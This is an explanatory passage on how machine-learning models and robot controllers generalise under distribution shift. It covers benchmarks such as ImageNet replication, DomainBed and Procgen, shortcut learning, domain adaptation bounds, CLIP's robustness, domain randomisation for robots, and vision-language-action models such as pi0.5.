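Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model that could produce the straight-line pattern, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each network has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². A network's accuracy is then

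$$\alpha = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose that the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, and lower the value in brackets by 0.35, a number chosen here to fit the results. The formula then predicts that the best network will fall from 82.9% to 72.6% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 42.6%. These predictions are within 1.5 points of the measured accuracies, so a single change in difficulty can account for most of the drop in two very different networks.

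*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that much of the drop came from the matching procedure. With only about ten judges per picture, the selection frequencies were noisy, so some pictures that seemed to match the originals were less recognisable. After the researchers remeasured the frequencies and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points.

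The ImageNet result is therefore weaker evidence of poor generalisation than it first appeared. However, Recht and colleagues also found that networks' accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on new pictures for a second benchmark, CIFAR-10. The new pictures that were hardest for the networks did not significantly reduce people's average accuracy, so the networks' drops on CIFAR-10 seem to have causes that don't affect human vision.

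### ObjectNet, WILDS and DomainBed

Other benchmarks from this period used larger changes. ObjectNet (2019) contains pictures of objects in unusual positions and from unusual camera angles. A household robot might face a similar change if it found a chair lying on its side. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 63.4% on the original ImageNet test and 44.1% on ObjectNet, according to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023).

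*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of datasets with shifts between training and test data that arise in real use, such as when wildlife cameras move to new sites or tissue samples come from new hospitals.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested algorithms designed to cope with such changes. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. An algorithm learns from all but one of a dataset's domains and is tested on the remaining one. With careful implementation, ordinary training to reduce average error did as well as the best specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing among its trained versions, since a developer can't base that choice on results from an environment the system hasn't entered.

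*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports an average accuracy of 66.6% for ordinary training over the seven datasets. Accuracy ranged from 40.9% on DomainNet, which mixes several styles of picture, to 98.0% on rotated digits. These scores are now out of date because pre-training on pictures from the whole web has largely replaced training on ImageNet alone, but researchers still use many of the same test pictures.

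### Shortcut learning

A recogniser that identifies birds by their background relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many of deep learning's problems come from relying on such shortcuts. They note that psychologists and educators have described similar behaviour in animals and students.

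One of the DomainBed tasks has a built-in shortcut. The network has to sort handwritten digits into low and high numbers. Each label is paired with a colour, and the digit's colour agrees with its label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures, depending on the domain. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so colour predicts them better than shape does. In the test domain, colour agrees with the label in only 10% of the pictures.

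*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* reports an accuracy of 21.1% for ordinary training, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Thirteen specialised algorithms scored between 20.3% and 27.6%, while the paper's own method reached 59.9%. The network could have used shape, which was as reliable in testing as in training, but colour predicted the labels better during training.

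Researchers have since found shortcuts in robot models too. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes that the problem persists when the collected pictures share a bias, such as similar backgrounds.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls it underspecification when models score equally well on familiar examples but behave differently elsewhere. *nnFoundation* (2026) gives a medical example with networks that mark structures in scans. The networks are scored on how well the area they mark overlaps with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. On scans from familiar medical centres, a network with pre-training scored 0.882 and the same type of network without it scored 0.876, a difference well within the uncertainty. On scans from a centre left out of training, they scored 0.833 and 0.796, and their uncertainty ranges no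 longer overlapped.

The test on familiar scans gave almost no indication of which network would do better at the new centre. In the purest cases of underspecification, networks differ only in their random starting values, but here the pre-trained network had learned from more scans.

### A limit on the error in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on the error after a change of surroundings. They call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. For a classifier *h* that chooses between two answers, and leaving out the allowance for limited samples, the bound is

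$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

*ε*<sub>S</sub> and *ε*<sub>T</sub> are the shares of mistakes in the source and the target. *H* is the set of classifiers that training could produce. The middle term is the divergence between the two distributions:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = \max_{h,h' \in H} \left|P_S(h \ne h') - P_T(h \ne h')\right|$$

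The divergence is the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in *H*, between how often the two disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. Measuring it requires pictures but no labels. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier in *H* can achieve. It is large when the right answers have changed, as with the guest's plate that has to stay on the table.

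The proof compares *h* with the best joint classifier. In the target, *h* can be wrong only where the joint classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target is at most their rate in the source plus the divergence. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and the divergence gives the bound.

Suppose a robot has to decide whether an object is a plate, and training can produce only two classifiers. One uses the object's shape and is wrong in 4% of cases in both the training kitchen and a new one. The other uses the blue cloth that usually lies under the plates. It is wrong in 3% of cases in the training kitchen and 58% in the new kitchen, which has no blue cloth. The two classifiers give different answers for 5% of the pictures from the training kitchen and 60% of those from the new one, so the divergence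 is 55%. The best joint classifier is the one that uses shape, and its error rates in the two kitchens add up to 8%.

| Classifier | Source error | Divergence | Best joint error | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 4% | 55% | 8% | 67% | 4% |
| Blue cloth | 3% | 55% | 8% | 66% | 58% |

The bound holds for both classifiers, but it is slightly lower for the one that fails. The bound can't predict a failure here because the divergence depends on the worst pair of classifiers in *H*, not on the one the robot uses.

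The problem is worse with large networks. Suppose a network can tell which of two kitchens a picture comes from 95% of the time, perhaps because the walls are different colours. If *H* contains two classifiers that disagree exactly on the pictures this network assigns to the new kitchen, the divergence is at least 95% − 5% = 90%. The bound then allows almost any error, even if wall colour doesn't affect how the robot recognises plates. Calculating *λ* also requires labelled pictures from the new kitchen.

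Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) presents a variant that uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. The variant has separate terms for changes in the correct labels and for the limited number of training examples. More examples from the old kitchen reduce only the second term.

The bound suggests training a network to ignore features that reveal where a picture came from, which would lower the divergence. DANN, an algorithm that does this, scored only 21.8% on the reversed colours. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that DANN made CLIP less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because the network lost useful features from its pre-training. Accuracy improved when the network kept information about a picture's style and ignored it only in the final classification.

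### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for a picture and its caption more similar, and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its list with the list for a short phrase describing each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the most similar. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP isn't trained on examples from the benchmark, although the web data it was trained on may contain very similar pictures.

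*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on seven shifted test sets by up to 75%. The paper measures effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted pictures beyond what a network's ImageNet score predicts. By Recht and colleagues' formula, a network that scores 80% on the original test should score 68.6% on the new one. If it scored 75%, its effective robustness would be 6.4 points.

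The captions don't seem to explain CLIP's advantage. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures, and the CLIP models were no more robust. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) measured robustness using a different collection of photographs as the baseline instead of ImageNet, and found that none of the models it tested, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others.

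CLIP might still have simply learned from pictures like those in the tests. LAION-400M, a public web collection used to train open versions of CLIP, contains near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings. For ImageNet's own training pictures, the figure is 0.04%.

In 2023, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues retrained CLIP without the pictures most similar to the test drawings. For each drawing, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every picture from a reduced version of LAION that resembled the drawing more closely than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures, and accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, would be expected to reach only about 14% on the drawings. Close matches therefore explained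 only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

Many other drawings remained in the data, however. The network could still learn about sketches in general from a sketch of a cat, even without any pictures that closely resembled a test sketch of a dog. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed the whole style for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled thousands of pictures by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions such as drawings, paintings and clip art. They trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million pictures and tested it on cleaned test sets.

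| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so more photographs didn't close the gap.

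CLIP trained only on photographs was as robust on other photographs, including those in ObjectNet, as the version trained on mixed web pictures. Robustness on photographs matters more for a robot than robustness on drawings, which its camera will rarely see. But the experiment did not remove unusual photographs from the training data, so it can't show whether CLIP generalises to new camera angles or has already learned from similar ones.

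In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled which styles and categories appeared together in the training data. They trained smaller CLIP models on training sets of comparable size and tested all the models on the same sketches.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
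| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of some other categories in the test | 28.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of categories that are not in the test | 36.9% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

The results partly support both explanations of CLIP's robustness. Training on the four other styles alone closed 43% of the gap between the lowest and highest scores, and adding sketches of unrelated categories brought this to 70%. CLIP had combined what it learned about an object with what it learned about a style, but training on examples of the exact combination still raised its scores a lot.

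The 28.1% result probably comes from another shortcut. If the network has seen sketches of only some of the possible answers, it can learn that a sketch must belong to one of those categories. The shortcut disappears when the training sketches show categories that are not possible answers.

In one test, CLIP recognised only 1.7% of very crude drawings when its training had included no other crude drawings of the same categories, compared with 50.7% when it had included them. Crude drawings activated fewer of the same neurons as other pictures of the same objects. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the network processed the drawings separately, so what it had learned about an object from photographs did not help it to recognise them.

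Broadly pre-trained models are also still sensitive to much smaller changes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) edited pictures in nine ways, including changing the brightness or contrast and compressing the file. Six large models from OpenAI and Meta were generally not robust to these edits, and classification accuracy fell. Additional fine-tuning made the models more robust without making them less useful.

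## Training in many varied simulations, from 2017

CLIP recognised drawings better when its training pictures covered more styles. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning also depend on varied training, and video games are a convenient way to measure this because a program can generate any number of levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, the game that Langosco and colleagues later used for their moved-coin experiment.

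Cobbe and colleagues trained controllers with PPO for 256 million time steps each, some on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. They then tested the controllers, without further training, on new levels from the same generator. They used a small network and a deeper one, and repeated each experiment five times.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
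|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved almost every training level but only two-thirds of the new ones, which means much of what they had learned applied only to the training levels. The deeper network had no advantage with 100 levels, but with 4,000 it was 17.5 percentage points ahead on new levels. Simple mazes required even more variety. A controller trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92.1% of them and 68.1% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes.

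*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Controllers overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough, probably because skills learned on easy levels helped with harder ones.

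In another experiment, the controllers always played the levels in the same order, starting again from the first after each failure. Their training scores rose steadily, and they became competent at the first several levels in most games. Cobbe and colleagues then shuffled the order, and the scores collapsed. They concluded that the controllers had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

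All of these tests used new levels from the same generator that had produced the training levels. Even an unlimited supply of such levels can't prepare a controller for changes the generator never makes, such as moving the coin in CoinRun.

### Domain randomisation

Engineers can vary a robot's training environment in a similar way by changing the settings of a simulator. This is domain randomisation, and it usually works as follows:

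1. The engineers list quantities that they can't measure exactly or that will differ between places, such as the friction of the floor, the mass of an object, the delay between a command and the movement, and the colour of the table.
2. They choose a range for each quantity.
3. At the start of every episode, the computer draws a value from each range and sets up a simulation with those values.
4. The controller acts in this simulation, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to raise its average reward over all the simulations.
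5. The engineers load the finished controller onto the real robot.

*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of learning robots, writes the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\big]$$

Here *ξ* is the set of values drawn for one simulation, *p* is the distribution they come from, and *π*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the controller with parameters *θ*. *J* is the expected total reward in that simulation.

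Suppose a robot carrying plates has half a metre to stop before it hits a table. The highest speed from which it can stop is √(2*μgd*), where *μ* is the friction coefficient, *d* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, rounded to 10 m/s². This gives 3 metres per second on a dry floor (*μ* = 0.9), 2 on a damp floor (*μ* = 0.4) and 1 on an oily floor (*μ* = 0.1). The controller can't sense the friction, so it must choose the same speed for all three floors. Its reward is the chosen speed if the robot stops in time and −10 if the robot hits the table.

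| Floors in training, equally often | Best speed on average | Reward on a dry floor | Reward on a damp floor | Reward on an oily floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 3 m/s | 3 | −10 | −10 |
| Dry and damp | 2 m/s | 2 | 2 | −10 |
| Dry, damp and oily | 1 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A controller trained on the narrowest range is fast on dry floors but crashes on every other floor, while one trained on the widest range never crashes but drives on dry floors at a third of the safe speed.

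How often each floor appears matters too. If only one simulation in 100 has an oily floor and the rest are divided equally between dry and damp, driving at 2 metres per second earns an average of 1.88, compared with 1 for the slower speed. Training then favours a controller that crashes on oil, even though oil is in the range. *Physical AI* likewise notes that a range containing the true value is of little use if the simulations almost never come near it.

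A controller with memory can avoid part of this trade-off, because it can estimate the friction from how much the wheels slip. If it trained on all three floors, its average reward would be 2 instead of 1, ignoring the time it takes to estimate the friction.

Experiments have found the same trade-off. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared how closely a humanoid robot's controller followed a commanded forward speed after training with different randomisation ranges. The error was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with a compromise between them. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that a little randomisation often improved performance under changed dynamics, but more could undo the gain. The best amount depended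 on the task and the learning algorithm.

For tasks that need precision, the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore advises measuring the robot's important properties first and randomising what remains uncertain.

### Locating objects with unrealistic pictures

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used the method to train networks that find an object on a table from a single camera image. The simulator covered the table, floor, robot and objects with random colours, gradients and chequered patterns, with no attempt at realism. It also varied the lights and the camera position and placed up to ten distractor objects in the scene. They hypothesised that, with enough variation, the network would handle a real picture as just another simulated one.

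Researchers trained networks in simulation to locate eight simple shapes, such as a cone and a cube, and tested them on 480 webcam pictures. The average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation, so the reality gap had shrunk but not disappeared. A Fetch robot using two of the best networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many of them on cluttered tables. Ordinary planning software controlled the arm, so only the robot's vision had been trained in simulation.

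Some kinds of variation mattered much more than others. Accuracy was much worse when training used fewer than 1,000 different sets of surface patterns. Without distractor objects in training, the average error on real pictures that contained them rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Keeping the simulated camera fixed raised the error to only 2.4 centimetres.

The simulated distractors didn't have to match the real ones, though. Tobin and colleagues trained another network in simulation to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, then placed the real can among other groceries. The robot picked it up in nine of ten attempts.

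### A robot hand that turns a Rubik's cube

Choosing ranges by hand is laborious, and a good choice can stop working when the hardware changes. OpenAI had used domain randomisation to train a controller that turned a block in a five-fingered robot hand to a series of requested orientations. On the real hand, it averaged 18.8 orientations in a row. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) ran the same controller after modifying the hand and the rest of the set-up, and reported in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that it averaged only 4.0.

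Their remedy was automatic domain randomisation, in which the computer sets the ranges. Training begins in a single simulation based on measurements of the real robot, so every range has zero width. From time to time, the computer sets one quantity to the edge of its range, draws the others at random and records how well the controller does. It moves that edge outwards by a fixed step if the average result over many such trials is above an upper threshold, and back if the average is below a lower one. The controller therefore gets harder simulations only once it can cope with the existing ones. Controllers that faced wide ranges from the start learned more slowly.

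Akkaya and colleagues measure the total amount of randomisation by

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right)$$

where *d* is the number of quantities, and *φ*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*L*</sup> and *φ*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*H*</sup> are the lower and upper ends of the range for quantity *i*. They compared several controllers on the block task, where the maximum was 50 successes in a row. Each controller had ten trials on the real hand.

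| Ranges in training | *H* | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early in training | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, same training time as the hand-chosen ranges | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest and largest training run | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated test used the manually chosen ranges. The controller trained on those ranges did slightly better on that test than the automatic version with equal training time, but much worse on the real robot hand. In the longest run, the ranges were at least twice as wide as the manually chosen ones by geometric mean. The controller from that run also had far more training, so wider ranges alone can't explain its lead.

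For the Rubik's cube, a standard program computed which faces to turn, and the network controlled the hand to turn them. Cameras tracked the cube's position, while sensors inside it measured the angles of its faces. By the end of training, the simulated cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres in width and from 36 to 158 grams in mass, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s². Development used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

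Each trial started with a solved cube, which the hand had to scramble, because scrambling requires the same skills as solving. The best controller completed 15 face turns, half of the test sequence, in six of ten trials. It completed the full sequence of 26 turns, about as hard as any scramble can be, in two trials. With cameras alone, it completed half the sequence in two trials but never all of it. The controller trained with hand-chosen ranges never reached the halfway point.

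The vision network's results show how misleading a test in simulation can be. When it was trained without domain randomisation, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4.0 degrees on simulated pictures and 128.8 degrees on real ones. With domain randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees on simulated pictures and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

### Legged robots on natural ground

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on simulated ground made of rigid shapes such as hills and steps. They first used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" network that received exact information about the ground and the forces on the feet. They then used DAgger to train a "student" to imitate the teacher using only the sensors in the robot's joints and body, with no camera. A history of recent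 sensor readings let the student estimate the terrain while walking. Throughout training, the computer selected terrains that the current controller could cross about 50 to 90% of the time.

Robots using the same controller then walked through mud, snow, running water, loose rubble and thick vegetation without further training. In a forest, an older hand-designed controller failed often, while the new one never did. In mud, robots walked at 0.34 metres per second with the new controller and at 0.20 between failures with the older one. The new controller also controlled two robots through four missions of an hour each in an underground robotics competition without a failure.

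Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the robot has only one gait, a trot, and moves fairly cautiously because it has to feel its way. In *Learning Robust, Agile, Natural Legged Locomotion Skills in the Wild*, Wang, Jiang and Chen (2023) consider gaits learned in simulation generally too cautious. When they added recordings of real animals to a four-legged robot's training, it became more agile and used less energy, and it could still cross stairs, rocks and slippery floors.

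### Walking and whole-body controllers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use simulation to train humanoid robots to walk, dance and carry things. Many of the robots' controllers learn to reproduce recorded human movements while keeping their balance. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) gives typical ranges for varying the simulated body of the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. The simulator changes the mass of the trunk by −2 to +5 kilograms, shifts the centre of mass by up to 10 centimetres along each axis and scales the masses of the body's parts by up to 10%.

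Training has become much faster. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) also trained a real G1 to lift boxes and to perform a dance of more than two minutes. Its set-up largely followed that of BeyondMimic, which had kept randomisation to a minimum, but varied randomisation made the robot steadier. *PolySim* (2025) trained a controller in several physics simulators at once, so that it couldn't rely on the errors of any one of them. The controller worked in a simulator it hadn't been trained in and on a real G1.

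Some controllers can follow movements that were not in their training data. *Humanoid-GPT* (2026) tested a G1 robot on four unfamiliar dances, and the robot's accuracy was close to that in simulation. In *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) needed only about 3.5 hours of recorded motion to train a controller that could follow new movements and run on a real robot. These results are good evidence that controllers can cross the reality gap, but following unfamiliar movements is a different test from handling unfamiliar terrain.

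Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes. The company trained the network that controls balance entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments and over 1,000 hours of human motion. The announcement gives no success rate for the task.

A controller that does better in simulation can still do worse on a real robot. *LoComposition* (2026) compared two controllers for a four-legged robot, one of which also learned to save energy. The one that didn't learn to save energy reached harder terrain in simulation, but it failed all five attempts at a real course with 10- and 20-centimetre platforms and a ramp. The energy-saving controller succeeded in four of five.

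### Why handling objects is harder

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, identify contact as a major source of simulator error. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and surfaces can alternate between sticking and slipping. To run faster, simulators often reduce contact to a few points and use simplified friction. A simulated gripper may then hold an object that would slip out of a real one. Most robot simulators also treat bodies as perfectly rigid, which is more accurate for a plate than for a dishcloth.

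Legged robots also have to deal with contact, and Lee and colleagues note that simulators can't represent mud or crumbling ground properly. But walking tolerates errors that handling objects often doesn't. A robot whose foot sinks two centimetres too far can correct its balance with the next step, whereas one whose finger is two centimetres out of place may knock over a glass, and no later movement will repair the damage.

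A kitchen robot also faces more variety than ANYmal did. ANYmal could walk without a camera, and its body was almost the same in every trial. The kitchen robot has to recognise objects and handle hundreds of shapes with different weights and surfaces. Random colours are easy to generate, but a simulated drawer or kettle needs a three-dimensional model with realistic moving parts.

Simulation has nevertheless produced good results in handling objects. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained controllers on simulated data alone, and the best one succeeded in 79.2% of real tests with a stationary robot, more than double the rate of the strongest alternative, a version of π0.5. The work covered rigid objects and objects with joints, such as doors. Deformable objects and tasks with a lot of contact remain open problems, and the researchers expect that reliable everyday use may still require data from the place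 where the robot will work.

### Conditions outside the chosen ranges

Domain randomisation seems to require designers to foresee everything that will vary. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states that a controller will be able to perform in a new environment if the chosen ranges cover that environment's true dynamics. The rare oily floor is a counterexample, because a controller trained for average performance can still do poorly in some conditions within those ranges. Its performance outside them is not guaranteed either.

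Designers sometimes overlook a source of error. They often add random errors that average zero to simulated sensor readings. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), a study of a dancing humanoid, points out that this doesn't represent an error that persists. If the robot's estimate of its position slips by one centimetre every second, it is 30 centimetres out after half a minute, whereas independent one-centimetre errors don't accumulate. Controllers trained without this kind of drift failed when they encountered it. Automatic domain randomisation wouldn't have solved the problem by itself, because it only widens the ranges of quantities that designers have already listed.

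ANYmal had never encountered mud or snow in simulation. Lee and colleagues also attached a 10-kilogram load, 22.7% of the robot's weight, which they had never simulated. With the load, the robot could still climb steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, but it couldn't climb any step using the older controller.

OpenAI's hand continued to turn the cube when Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe. They didn't measure success rates for these tests, but they did take measurements in simulation. There, disabling a random joint made failures much more common at first. The failure rate then fell as the network's memory registered the change, but performance never fully recovered.

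A likely explanation is that unfamiliar conditions can affect a robot in familiar ways. ANYmal's training included uneven ground, varied friction and random pushes. When the robot's foot sinks into mud or catches on a branch, the joint sensors register something similar to a missed step or a push, and the same correction often works. Akkaya and colleagues applied this idea deliberately, using random neural networks to generate disturbances in place of physical effects missing from the simulator.

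Designers therefore don't have to foresee every cause, as long as the training covers its effects on the robot and the right response stays the same. A cliff is an exception. Lee and colleagues note that their robot will walk off one if told to, because without a camera it can't detect the edge in time to stop.

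## Robot models pre-trained on large datasets, from 2022

Several research groups record real tasks in many places and train one large network on all the recordings, so they do not have to build simulated homes.

Google's RT-1 (2022) learned from about 130,000 demonstrations, which people recorded with 13 robots over 17 months. For RT-2 (2023), Google's researchers started with a network that had already learned from pictures and text on the web. They trained it to output robot movements as strings of numbers, just as it output words. They hoped a robot could then handle objects that appeared on the web but not in the robot recordings. In the same year, researchers from many laboratories pooled their data in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot.

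### How a vision-language-action model works

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. They started with a vision-language model, a network trained on web data to give written answers to questions about pictures. The network divides its input into small units called tokens, such as parts of words and patches of an image, and calculates its output from all of them together. To control a robot, it also needs the positions of the robot's joints and a way to output movements.

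Training is a form of imitation learning with the objective

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\big]$$

Here *o*<sub>*t*</sub> is the camera images and joint positions at time *t*, *ℓ* is the written instruction, and *a*<sub>*t*:*t*+*H*</sub> is the chunk of actions that the demonstrator performed next. The network, with parameters *θ*, assigns a probability to every possible chunk. Training raises the probability of the demonstrator's chunk, on average over all the recordings.

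Using probabilities avoids a problem with averaging. Suppose half the demonstrators move the arm past a vase on the left and half on the right. A network that outputs a single movement and is trained to minimise squared error would learn the average of the two and hit the vase. A network that outputs probabilities can give each side a probability of one half and then pick one.

π0.5 outputs movements in two forms. In the first stage of training, a compression method called FAST turns each chunk into a short series of tokens, so the network can learn movements and text in the same way. Producing tokens one after another is too slow for controlling a robot, however. The second stage therefore adds a smaller network, the action expert, which produces the whole chunk by flow matching. During training, the computer mixes the demonstrator's commands *a* with random noise *ω*:

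$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega$$

where *τ* lies between 0 and 1. The action expert receives the mixture and has to predict the difference *ω* − *a*. If the demonstrator's command was 0.6, the noise is −0.4 and *τ* is 0.25, the mixture is −0.15 and the correct prediction is −1. In use, the action expert starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. With perfect predictions, each step in this example would add 0.1, taking the command from −0.4 to 0.6. Different starting noise can lead to different valid movements, such as passing the vase on either side.

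Before it moves, π0.5 also writes down what to do next. Given the instruction "put away the dishes", it might output "pick up the plate" and then the movements for that step:

$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)$$

The movements depend on the sensor readings and on *ℓ̂*, the subtask that the model has written, but not directly on the overall instruction. Writing the subtask and choosing the movements can therefore benefit from different data. Recordings from another robot can improve how the arm picks up a plate, while pictures from the web can help the model recognise which object is a plate.

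Black and colleagues combined five kinds of training data in the first stage:

- about 400 hours of housework by wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes;
- recordings from fixed robot arms, which are lighter and easier to transport, in a wider range of homes;
- laboratory recordings from many types of robot, including those in Open X-Embodiment;
- labels that name the current subtask and mark the relevant objects in the picture;
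- web pictures with captions, questions and answers, and object locations.

Only 2.4% of the training examples in the first stage came from wheeled robots doing housework. The second stage specialised the model for that work. It left out the laboratory recordings, kept only successful attempts below a set length, and added examples in which experts told a robot which subtask to do next. The first stage took 280,000 training steps and the second 80,000.

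### More places rather than more repetitions

Pooling data raises the question of what kind of variety helps most. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how performance in new places depends on the training data and fitted the curve

$$Y = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

*Y* is the shortfall, which is 1 minus the controller's score on a scale from 0 to 1. *X* is the number of training environments, objects, or environment-object pairs. The exponent *α* is negative, so the shortfall shrinks as *X* grows. This power law approximately fitted the results for new environments, new objects, and both together. When the number of environments and objects was fixed, there was no clear power law for the number of demonstrations, probably because another demonstration in the same kitchen adds little information about how worktops and lighting vary between kitchens.

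With the invented values *β* = 0.8 and *α* = −0.5, halving the shortfall takes four times as many environments. The fit had only six data points, too few to tell whether the shortfall has a floor, a part that would remain however many environments were added. The table compares this curve with another invented one, *Y* = 0.05 + 0.75*X*<sup>−0.58</sup>, which has a floor of 5%.

| Training environments | Shortfall without a floor | Shortfall with a floor |
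|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 40% | 39% |
| 16 | 20% | 20% |
| 32 | 14% | 15% |
| 1,600 | 2% | 6% |

With 32 or fewer environments, measurement error could easily hide the difference between the two curves. At 1,600, one curve predicts three times as much failure as the other, so extrapolating from a few dozen environments is risky.

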